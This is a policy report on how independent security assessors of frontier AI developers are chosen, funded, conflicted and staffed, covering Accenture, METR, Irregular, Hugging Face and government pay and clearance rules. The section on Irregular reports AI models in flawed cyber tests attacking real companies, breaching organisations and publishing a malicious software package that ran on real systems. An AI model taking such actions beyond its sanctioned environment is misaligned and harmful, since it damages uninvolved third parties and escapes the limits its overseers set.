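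A client with few assessors to choose from should therefore care more about what else a firm sells to the developer than about changing firms often. The CBEST regulators favor changing testers because different firms use different methods. That is still a good reason, but it concerns skill rather than independence, and a client can get the same benefit by adding one or two outsiders to an existing team.

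### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' independence took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state regulator for two years and randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules, leaving the other 240 under the old ones.

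Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the original visit. In the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which suggests that honest reports gave them a reason to change. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from choosing better auditors.

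This is strong evidence that auditors whom the client chooses and pays can produce nearly worthless reports. But the researchers simultaneously changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked, so a government can't tell from the experiment which of these changes it could leave out.

Security audits differ from pollution audits in two ways. A second technician can measure the same chimney and get the right answer, but nobody knows how many routes to a developer's weights remain open. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the work, so an auditor chosen at random was unlikely to be incompetent. A security firm chosen at random could send experts in office networks to inspect chips for tampering.

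Repeat checks carry over from financial auditing better than random assignment does. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, or the board could secretly plant a weakness and see whether the assessors report it. If an assessor declares 20 controls sound and five aren't, re-testing four of the 20 at random has about a 72% chance of including at least one of the five. Repeat checks can catch an assessor who skipped the work or hid a bad result, but they won't reveal an attack route that neither team thought of.

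### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic appointed Accenture to evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It presents Accenture's experience of helping businesses and governments deploy AI as an advantage for the work. That experience also creates a conflict of interest, because some of the AI Accenture deploys is Anthropic's.

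Anthropic and Accenture had expanded their commercial partnership in December 2025, when Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic.

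A limit on income from one client would not catch this. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue. The sum might matter much more to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, so a client should also apply any limit to the unit whose managers sign the report.

Accenture's work with Anthropic would break the SEC's ban on auditors going into business with a client. An auditor may be an ordinary customer of a client, so using Claude would be acceptable, but a joint business group and a jointly launched product go well beyond that. A damaging report on Claude could also hurt Accenture's sales. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers, according to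 The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture doesn't meet that condition either.

Anthropic openly says that it will pay Accenture directly for now but wants pooled or government money to fund such work in the long term, The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports. The deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can appoint other assessors and Accenture can work for Anthropic's rivals. Pooled funding would end the direct payment, but the two companies would still have their joint business.

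Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets its own test, which is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well pass because it is so large. The test is weak here because it has no explicit rule against shared business.

Accenture's announced work concerns models, where its commercial knowledge is somewhat useful. But a client other than Anthropic that wants an assessment of theft by a state should look for a firm without Accenture's commercial ties, especially if Anthropic uses Cyber.AI to defend itself.

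### The dispute over METR's ties

The objections to METR are mostly about people's ties to AI developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that it takes no funding from frontier developers.

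If the dates are right, the board seat would not have broken the SEC's rule on relatives while the investigation was under way. A similar rule would keep the investigator out of METR's next assessment of OpenAI, at least if the foundation counts as part of the client. A client could also ask when the talks about the seat began. The former Anthropic employee is a simpler case. The SEC lets people join their old employer's auditor but bars them from auditing the period when they worked there, so METR could assign this person to other developers.

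*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) goes further and argues that METR would fail the standard for accountants. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared centre with some of them. Rule 2-01 lists spouses and close relatives but not friends or neighbours, so these connections could disqualify METR only under the general test of what a reasonable investor would think. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

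METR's finances are better protected. It is funded mainly by donations, refuses those from employees of frontier developers, and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, previously said it was open to some donations from developers' staff, so the policy has become stricter. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It can therefore withstand losing a developer's goodwill, though it still depends on developers for access and large amounts of free model use.

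Another allegation is that money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares, ultimately supports METR. The writer Kevin Bass makes this claim, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats it but has not verified it. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Even if the claim is true, a donor's shares are a weaker conflict of interest than shares the assessor owns. How much they matter depends on how much of METR's income comes from that donor. METR names many supporters on its website but not how much they gave, and publishing the largest amounts would help to settle the question.

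Anthropic has also separated the six METR employees in its offices from the rest of METR. Colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects secrets and keeps some of METR's other interests out of the assessment, but it doesn't address any friendships between the assessors and Anthropic's staff.

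### Who should pay, and who should choose

Who chooses a security assessor and who pays it are separate decisions. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of a company's auditor from managers to the board, but the company still pays. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on public companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on any one company or broker.

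| Arrangement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays and chooses | It can start at once | The assessor may fear losing the next contract |
| All developers pay a levy | No single developer can withhold the money | Developers may still dominate the body that spends it |
| A regulator pays | The assessor answers to the public | Politicians can cut the budget, and the regulator must recognise skill |
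| An outside body assigns assessors from a list | Developers can't shop for a lenient one | It fails if the list is short or includes weak firms |

Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay market rates. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation. These rules are stricter than an ordinary consultancy contract, but they don't remove the wish for repeat business. Brundage and colleagues note that developers also control access to future models, which can put pressure even on an unpaid assessor.

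They do not recommend a single payment model because evidence on the alternatives is scarce. The results from Gujarat favour combining a levy, an outside body that assigns assessors, and repeat checks. For security assessments, the outside body should choose at random among teams with the right specialism for the task. The developer could object to a team because of a documented conflict of interest, such as work for a rival, but not because the team had been harsh in other assessments.

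Money shouldn't be the obstacle. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. If each audit cost $5 million a year, the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest would pay for 40. Until someone sets up a fund, a board can weaken the link between an assessor's verdict and its income by agreeing the fee for two or three years upfront and making it payable even if the developer ends the work early.

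### How strict to be when experts are scarce

The estimate of about 150 available people excludes anyone with ties to a developer. Including people with ties would enlarge the pool, perhaps by a lot, but clients would get less honest assessments, and it is unclear how much less honest.

The earlier formula for a clean test can include the chance that assessors withhold what they find. If a team finds a way into an insecure developer with probability *d*, and reports it with probability *h*, the client's confidence after a clean report depends on *d* × *h*. An expert team with ties to the developer might have a *d* of 90% and an *h* of 70%. A clean report from that team raises confidence that the developer is secure from 50% to 73%, while one from an entirely honest team with a *d* of 20% raises it only to 56%. The experts remain the better choice until their *h* falls below 22%.

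Gujarat's auditors fell short of that threshold, though it seems low. Even if every plant they reported was a real offender, their *h* for particulates was only about 12% (7 out of 59). At that rate, a clean report from the expert team would raise confidence to just 53%. Well-known security specialists have more reputation to lose than those auditors had, so 12% is probably too pessimistic for them. But a client can test skill in advance much more easily than honesty.

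The strictest rules should apply to the people who control the verdict. The lead assessor should have no shares in the developer, no close relative in a senior job there and no other business with it. The lead assessor should also sign the report by name. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that such signatures improve results. Specialists with ties to the developer could still examine particular systems if they disclose those ties and give the lead assessor their raw logs and notes instead of a summary. In specialisms with only a handful of qualified people, such as chip tampering, a client may have to accept someone the developer recently employed, and should then pay someone else to repeat part of the work.

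## Ownership and commercial ties between security firms and developers

A ban on business ties with a developer would exclude Accenture and most of the big companies that investigate state intrusions. Google owns Mandiant. Microsoft and Amazon, whose security teams track state attackers across their clouds, have each invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Many smaller security firms sell to developers or share investors with them.

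### Tracing ties before an appointment

A client can find most ties with public documents and a few direct questions.

1. Identify the legal entity that would sign the contract, and follow its ownership up to the parent company.
2. Look up the parent's investments. Companies listed in the US disclose large holdings in their filings with the SEC, and private firms usually announce who led a funding round.
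3. Search from the developer's side too, in its lists of suppliers, partners and companies with early access to its models.
4. Compare investors. A fund with shares in both the security firm and the developer gains from a kind verdict even if neither company owns any of the other.
5. Ask the named assessors about past employers, shares and options.
6. Get all this in a signed declaration, with a duty to report changes and a right to end the contract.

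The last step matters because ownership can change quickly. In June 2026 the head of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, was still reluctant to have a single dominant investor, according to Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026). By 3 September he had agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia.

A client should check a security firm's investors as well as its customers, as Method Security shows. Method red-teams live infrastructure and counts US Cyber Command as a customer, so it appears to be one of the few private firms with the right experience. But Help Net Security's *Method Security raises $140 million to deploy AI cyber defense* (2026) says that Method works with OpenAI on "critical security initiatives". Thrive Capital, which co-led Method's new funding round, also led a large round for OpenAI in October 2024. Method could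 still supply specialists for an assessment of OpenAI, but it shouldn't lead one.

### How each tie could bend a verdict

The table ranks the ties roughly from most to least serious. The order and the remedies are matters of judgement, and a small investment can matter less than a large contract.

| Tie | How it could bend the verdict | What a client could do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The firm may go easy on its owner and be hard on the owner's rivals | Never let the firm assess its owner |
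| Investor | A bad report lowers the value of the stake | Use the firm's specialists, but choose another lead |
| Reseller | Buyers may avoid a product that looks unsafe | Use the firm's specialists, but choose another lead |
| Cloud supplier | The firm would judge its own data centres | Have another firm check those sites |
| Developer is a customer | The firm may fear losing the work | Count the fees towards a limit on income |
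| Partner with early access to models | The developer can withdraw the access | Make the developer guarantee access whatever the verdict |
| Former employer | The assessor may feel loyalty, hold a grudge or own shares | Keep the person away from systems they built |

Ownership and investment come first because they involve much larger sums than any fee. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that it held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. If a damning report cut the value of a $1 trillion developer by 1%, an investor with a 27% stake would lose $2.7 billion, while even a thorough audit costs only several million dollars a year.

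An assessor that belongs to a rival is tempted instead to exaggerate faults. This is less harmful than it sounds, because a team that claims to have reached the weights can be required to show how, and a clean report from a rival that looked hard for faults is convincing. In the earlier example, a clean report would raise confidence to 91% if the experts hid nothing, compared with 73% for the experts with ties to the developer.

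A rival's team would probably find less, because no developer will readily show a rival its designs. The direction of the bias is also hard to guess when a company is both rival and investor, as Google is to Anthropic.

### Who is tied to whom

The table lists the main known ties as of December 2026, with the year of each deal or of the statement that revealed it. Later funding rounds may have changed the ownership stakes. "To check" means that a client still has to ask whether there is a tie.

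| Firm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Owner is a rival and cloud supplier (2025) | Owner is an investor and cloud supplier (2023) | Owner (2022) | Owner is a rival |
| Microsoft threat intelligence | Investor and cloud supplier (2019) | Investor and cloud supplier (2025) | Rival | Rival |
| Amazon security teams | Cloud supplier (2025), investor (2026) | Investor and cloud supplier (2023) | Rival | Cloud supplier (2021) |
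| CrowdStrike | To check | Early access to a model (2026) | Partner (2024) | Partner on a benchmark (2025) |
| Palo Alto Networks | To check | Early access to a model (2026) | Partner and customer (2025) | To check |
| Irregular | Customer (2026) | Customer (2026) | Customer (2026) | Customer (2026) |
| Method Security | Joint security work and a shared investor (2026) | To check | To check | To check |
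| Armadin | To check | Shared investor (2026) | Google Ventures is an investor (2026) | To check |
| Hugging Face | Buyer is an investor (2026) | Buyer is an investor (2025), evaluation talks (2026) | Google is an investor (2023) | Hosts its open models |

Mandiant would be a strong candidate on skill alone, but through its owner, Google, it has an indirect interest in Anthropic as well as in Google's own models. Google held 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court filings that became public in March 2025.

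Amazon's security staff know the buildings and servers that Anthropic uses better than most outsiders could. But if they assessed Anthropic's security, they would be checking their own employer's work. Amazon also said in November 2024 that it was investing a total of $8 billion in Anthropic.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell to many industries, so one developer's fees probably matter little to them. Early access to a developer's models matters more. In April 2026 Anthropic gave both companies Mythos Preview before any general release so that they could find and fix software flaws. A security firm that loses access to the strongest models may fall behind its competitors, so a developer could punish it for an unwelcome verdict by withdrawing access, without cancelling any contract.

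A founder who starts a new security firm may still have commercial ties to the owner of the old one. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and sold it to Google, now runs Armadin, whose AI agents search for weaknesses as hackers would. Reuters' *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026) lists Google Ventures and Menlo Ventures among its backers, and Menlo is also a prominent investor in Anthropic. A client who chose Armadin to avoid Google, Mandiant's owner, would still be hiring a firm in which Google holds shares.

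### Irregular's customers and its failed tests

Irregular, an Israeli firm with about 50 employees, is unusually well placed to know the scale because its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* points out. His authorship gives him a reason to defend the scale, though it isn't a financial tie to any developer. If an assessment suggests that the scale's benchmarks are wrong, someone else should judge whether they are.

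The commercial ties are more serious. Irregular tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, told Globes (*Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, 2026) that it also helps train models to be safer, so it may end up judging its own work. If these four developers were its only customers and paid equal fees, each would provide 25% of its income, well above the usual limits of 10% or 15% on income from a single client. Irregular also works for governments, which would lower that share.

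In 2026 some of Irregular's tests went badly wrong. One exercise asked a model to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the fictional name matched a real web domain and that the test environment had internet access by mistake. Some models then attacked the real company. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had told its models they were offline, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had compromised three organisations. In one case a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

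Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar cases, and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular attributed all four developers' cases to the same issue.

Lahav told Bloomberg, in *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, that leaving the internet on was a human error and that the fix was very straightforward. But the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July, apparently before Irregular knew. Irregular says they happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in, among logs already full of legitimate attacks. This fairly explains why the problem was hard to see, but an assessor of a developer's defences must check whether a supposedly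 isolated system has a way out.

Irregular's public disclosures are more revealing about its independence. In early August it declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month it published its own account, which it said was timed "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". Google had not yet disclosed its case, although Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. The account did not give the total number of incidents.

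Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said of Irregular's postmortem that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" (The Record, *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*). AISI, which had its own incidents that summer, named the models, counted the incidents and promised an independent review. Security firms have good reasons to let clients speak first, and Irregular says it made sure the affected parties knew. But a board or regulator that relies on an assessor can't accept a disclosure timetable set by the developer's public relations. Irregular could contribute specialists to an assessment of any of its four clients, under a lead who controls what the client learns and when.

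### Hugging Face and its new owner

In October Anthropic said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator. Six weeks earlier Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* describes only an agreement, so anyone considering Hugging Face as an evaluator should check whether the sale has closed. Even if it hasn't, the incentives exist because the three founders plan to join Nvidia.

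Hugging Face may meet Anthropic's condition that evaluators own no Anthropic shares, but Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia also sells chips to AI developers and competes with them by releasing its own models.

For theft by a state, the most serious of these conflicts concerns chips. An assessor has to judge the chips and their maker's promises, and here the maker, Nvidia, would own the assessor. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, so Nvidia could gain if the assessor judged those more harshly than Nvidia's. Nvidia promises to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware, but that promise doesn't cover what evaluators write. It also says its engineers can improve Hugging Face's model evaluation, which would involve Nvidia more closely in the evaluations.

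Hugging Face knows a great deal about AI models and has fought off OpenAI's agents on its own network. That experience could leave it with a grudge against OpenAI, and it doesn't show that Hugging Face understands how an intelligence service recruits staff or tampers with supplies. Nobody has announced what Hugging Face would evaluate at Anthropic. It could be a reasonable choice for narrow work on models if Nvidia had no say in the findings.

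### What firms say in their defence

Security firms with ties to developers usually say that they separate their assessors from the rest of the company and that a dishonest verdict would ruin their reputation.

Separation between a security team and its parent company can work. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, applies the same disclosure deadline to Google's products as to other companies'. But others can verify the individual flaws it publishes, whereas few people can check an assessor's overall judgement of a developer.

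In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft published a likely explanation for the theft that September, told a US government review board in November that it was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft's investigators may have been honest, but any separation between them and the rest of the company did not lead to a prompt correction. A client should therefore ask who can edit or delay a report, and whether the assessors' bonuses depend on sales to the developer.

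Irregular's experience suggests that embarrassing failures don't necessarily cost a firm its customers. Nevo said that the firm had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. By late September investors were discussing a funding round at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). The customers may have concluded that the error was minor and the firm still skilled. But Irregular's income depends on its reputation with developers, and a lenient assessor could also have an excellent reputation with them.

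### Firms without a known material tie

All the big companies in the table have material ties to the developers. Some smaller firms are worth checking, but they may have such ties too.

- Volexity investigates state intrusions, and in 2021 it was among the first to report that Chinese hackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's email servers. It is small, and investigating break-ins is poor preparation for inspecting chips or staff vetting.
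- SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, markets such networks for testing AI, so a client should ask whether any developer buys them.
- TrustedSec and Black Hills Information Security test companies' defences. A client would have to ask which of their staff have worked on state operations. TrustedSec's chief technology officer has publicly criticised Irregular, but his firm also sells security tests.

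The main weakness of these firms is breadth, since none is an obvious source of all the specialists that an assessment needs. A client could have one of them lead the assessment and hire individual specialists to fill the gaps, including some from companies tied to developers. This could work as long as the lead firm sees the specialists' raw evidence and no developer can end the firm's access to the models it needs.

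## Pay and clearances in government hiring of security assessors

A government that wants assessors without commercial ties can employ them itself, but it must compete with developers for the same few people and usually offers much lower salaries. Recruits who will handle classified information may also wait months for a security clearance, which is the government's permission for that person to see it.

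### What the jobs pay

The US government pays most of its white-collar staff on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades. An experienced security specialist would normally be in grade 13, 14 or 15. In the Dallas area, grade 13 starts at $115,711 and grade 15 at $160,836, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). The top three steps of grade 15 there all pay $197,200, because the law caps this pay at one of the rates for senior officials in the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Pay is higher in San Francisco, but the cap is the same, so more of the senior staff there reach it.

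Two departments can pay cyber specialists more. The Department of Homeland Security's *Career Tracks* lists typical starting salaries for 2025 of $106,700 to $214,500 for technical staff with at least five years' experience and up to $239,500 for executives. Salaries in Washington are 10% higher. In rare cases the department can exceed these amounts for widely recognised experts.

The Defense Department's special rates are aimed more directly at people who know how to break into networks. Its civilian intelligence staff in grades 11 to 15 earn 65% to 80% on top of base pay if they are certified as exploitation analysts or network operators. A certified operator in grade 13 starts at $154,573, according to the department's *Targeted Local Market Supplement for Selected DCIPS Cyber Certified Work Roles* (2026). Moving from that salary to the first step of the same grade on the ordinary Dallas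 scale would cut the operator's pay by 25%. A regulator without special rates would therefore struggle to hire even from other parts of the government.

These supplements also have limits. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Excepted Service Targeted Local Market Supplement*, an earlier table for the department's other cyber staff, capped pay at $191,900. Grade 14 reached the cap at its seventh step and every step of grade 15 paid the same amount, so employees promoted from the top of grade 14 took on more responsibility without a raise.

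The table compares these salaries with others an assessor might be offered. Figures marked "about" are rounded from 2025 pay scales and job advertisements. They are less certain than the rest, especially for contractors, whose advertised ranges are wide.

| Employer and role | Salary a year | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| US General Schedule, grades 13 to 15, Dallas (2026) | $115,711–$197,200 | Federal pension |
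| Homeland Security, technical track (2025) | $106,700–$214,500 | 10% more in Washington |
| Defence intelligence, certified operator in grade 13 (2026) | From $154,573 | Federal pension |
| California, senior IT specialist | About $110,000–$150,000 | State pension |
| New York State, senior IT specialist or manager | About $95,000–$130,000 | State pension |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | About £65,000–£145,000 | Civil-service pension |
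| EU contract agent, highest function group | About €50,000–€100,000 | Allowance for many who move abroad, and EU tax instead of national income tax |
| Cleared US contractor with intrusion skills | About $150,000–$250,000 | Varies by firm |
| OpenAI or Anthropic, experienced security engineer | About $300,000–$400,000 | Equity, which can be worth as much as the salary |

The British institute pays above the civil-service scale by keeping staff on ordinary grades and adding a technical allowance, which makes up more than half of the highest pay packages. American departments have less freedom over pay. The Homeland Security and Defense Department systems each have their own statute (eCFR, *Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS)*, 2021; Department of Defense, *DoDI 1400.25-V3006*, 2017), so another regulator can't simply copy their rates.

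Equity is the hardest part of a developer's offer for a regulator to match. Its value is uncertain, but it may double an employee's pay. A regulator can't offer shares in the companies it assesses, so it would have to make up some of the difference in cash.

### What a six-person team would cost

The next table illustrates the cost of a team working full-time for a year. The civil-service team has one person in grade 15, two in grade 14 and three in grade 13, all at step 5 of the Dallas pay scale. Benefits and payroll taxes are assumed to add $55,000 per employee. The contractors' hourly rate already covers those costs and their firm's profit.

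| How the team is paid | Pay per person | Total cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $131,140 to $182,282 | $1.2 million |
| Top of Homeland Security's technical range | $214,500 | $1.6 million |
| Developer salary without equity | $360,000 (assumed) | $2.5 million |
| Contractor rates | $300 an hour for 1,800 hours (assumed) | $3.2 million |
| Developer salary with equity | $360,000 plus $300,000 in equity (assumed) | $4.3 million |

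At these prices, a contractor costs as much for six months as a Homeland Security employee does for a year. A government would therefore save money by hiring contractors for a single three-month assessment, and by employing its own staff if it has to supervise several developers continuously.

The most expensive team costs about $3.1 million a year more than the cheapest. That is a lot for a small state office, but not for a national government that thinks the theft of a frontier model would be a serious loss. Pay rules are more often the obstacle to hiring than the size of the budget.

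### What audits of special pay have found

Homeland Security's system is the closest test of whether a government can hire cyber specialists by paying them more, and its results are disappointing. Congress authorised it in 2014, but the department didn't publish its rules until August 2021 and made its first hire six months later. Almost 2,000 cybersecurity posts were still vacant in mid-2024, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024). About half of the people hired through the system were entry level.

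The department's inspector general later found that the system had brought in several hundred people, although the department had hoped for thousands. FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reports that the inspector general blamed the department's trouble hiring such staff on inconsistent hiring practices, higher pay in private companies and complicated clearance rules. Higher government salaries would not address the hiring practices or the clearance rules.

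According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*, 94% of the system's recruits stayed for two years. But the system opened in November 2021, so very few people could have been there that long by mid-2024. Even if the rate held, a team of six would have only a 69% chance of keeping everyone for two years, and losing one person would matter more if no one else on the team understood chips.

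CISA, the department's cyber agency, paid retention bonuses of 10% to people in certain jobs and 20% to 25% to individuals with unusual skills, as MeriTalk explains. It spent more than $138 million on them between the 2020 and 2024 financial years. The inspector general found that it hadn't aimed the money narrowly at people with special skills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025).

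The agency also made $1.4 million in improper back payments to 348 people, about $4,000 each, but this was only 1% of the total. The more serious failure was that the personnel office kept no records of who received bonuses or how much they got, according to The Record's *DHS inspector general*. Nobody could therefore check whether recipients stayed longer than similar colleagues who got no bonus, so the audit is very weak evidence about whether bonuses work, though it is good evidence of bad management.

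CISA employees told Cybersecurity Dive that the report lacked context and could become an excuse to end a vital programme. By December 2025 the administration was ending the programme. Its bonuses had covered nearly half of CISA's staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025).

The programme's mistake was probably paying so many people. It cost about $27.6 million a year, enough to raise nine six-person teams from ordinary civil-service pay to the developer package in the table. A new regulator could pay a few dozen specialists very well for that money, provided it recorded why each one qualified and tracked who left.

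Before hiring assessors, the government would need to know which specialists it lacks. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of the agencies that could supervise developers' security. GAO has asked the department to fully analyse its cyber workforce. The department agreed, and in July 2025 it expected to finish by 20 December 2026.

### What a clearance permits and who can get one

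A US clearance makes someone eligible to see information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The person also needs a work-related reason to see each item. Much of what agencies know about foreign intrusion methods has further restrictions, so even a Top Secret clearance may not be enough to see it. A clearance also doesn't show that its holder can assess a data centre.

A person can apply for a clearance only if a government body or an approved contractor sponsors them and has a reason to give them access.

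| Assessor | Who can sponsor | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employee | The employing agency | Normally US citizens only |
| Private US contractor | A firm approved for classified work | The firm needs a classified contract |
| California or New York official | Homeland Security or another federal agency | Usually Secret at most, and the agency can refuse |
| British official | The employing department | Usually needs several years' residence in the UK |
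| EU official | The Commission, after the person's home country has done the vetting | Covers EU secrets and gives no right to see American ones |

A state regulator can therefore obtain clearances only if the federal government sponsors them, under a programme for state and local officials that a 2010 executive order created. An administration that dislikes a state's AI law could decline to sponsor that state's assessors, or sponsor them and share nothing useful. European officials are in a similar position, because although the US and the EU have had an agreement on exchanging classified information since 2007, the US government still decides what to send.

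A Top Secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in 2025. If a contractor hires someone without one for $200,000 a year, and the new employee can do nothing useful while waiting, the contractor loses about $133,000. Spread over four years, that is $33,000 a year, so the contractor should be willing to pay about 17% more for someone who already has a clearance. If half of the waiting time is productive, the premium falls to about 8%. Surveys that simply compare the pay of cleared and uncleared workers can overstate this premium, because cleared workers often have scarcer skills too.

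The RAND study of compliance regimes by Mitch and colleagues describes two ways to vet developers' own staff. The government could sponsor full clearances for people in sensitive jobs, even without a federal contract. This would exclude foreign researchers, and the agency that does the vetting already has a backlog. Alternatively, the government could run only selected checks, for example for ties to foreign intelligence services, and leave the decision to the employer. This option could cover foreigners but would need new legal authority. A regulator could also use it for foreign assessors, although passing the check wouldn't give them access to classified information.

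Intelligence agencies can share some information with people who lack clearances. Mitch and colleagues describe how an agency could write a "tearline", a version of a secret report that is safe to pass on, about a current attack on AI companies. A lead agency would send it to the companies' security teams, who would search their networks and report back even if they found nothing. A state or European regulator could use the same text and would learn about one known attack, but not how the attacker usually thinks.

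### What former intelligence officers may write

American and British intelligence officers have a duty of secrecy for life. Former staff of American intelligence agencies must normally submit any writing related to their work for review before showing it to outsiders. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he hadn't submitted, although the government did not claim in the case that the book revealed secrets. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 forbids former members of the intelligence services to disclose anything about their intelligence work without permission, and it has no public-interest defence.

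Depending on what the officer signed, the review may extend to a confidential report for a client. For example, an assessor might know that a foreign service has tampered with a particular type of network device but be unable to say so in the report. The assessor can still write that the developer never inspects these devices and that an altered one would give access to the model weights. The client then learns about the gap but not why it is more urgent than 20 others, even though that ranking was the main reason for hiring a former officer.

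Agencies may also want to protect methods they use themselves. A reviewer could remove a warning because it reveals too much about American operations, even if the same method threatens an American developer. The client would see only a gap in the text, or possibly no sign that anything had been removed.

A contract can reduce these problems. It should require the former officer to say, before the work starts, which agencies must review the report, and it should allow time for those reviews. It should also state whether the developer agrees to let those agencies read its confidential details. Each finding should rest on evidence from the developer's own systems, so that a colleague without a secrecy duty can check it. If the ranking depends on secrets, the assessor can put the reasons in a classified annex for a cleared official, but a client with no such official has to take the ranking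 on trust.

### How other industries built inspectorates

In the American regimes that Mitch and colleagues compared, much depends on the number and skill of inspectors. The office that enforces health-privacy rules covers more than a million organisations. Its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. At one point it had 60 investigators, fewer than one for every 16,000 organisations. FedRAMP took so long to make decisions that some federal agencies used cloud services it hadn't approved.

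Self-reporting was a poor substitute. Defence contractors could at first declare for themselves that they met the Pentagon's security rules. When auditors visited a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections, such as requiring more than a password to log in. Automated checks weren't reliable either. Some of the scanners used to certify businesses that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses passed.

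The chemical and nuclear regimes are better models because their inspectors deal with particular sites. Homeland Security's chemical inspectors worked with each plant on a security plan that had to meet 18 goals, such as deterring theft, but the plant chose how to meet them. However, the department did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and the law behind the programme expired in 2023. To make good use of skilled inspectors, a regulator also needs current rules and the power to enforce them.

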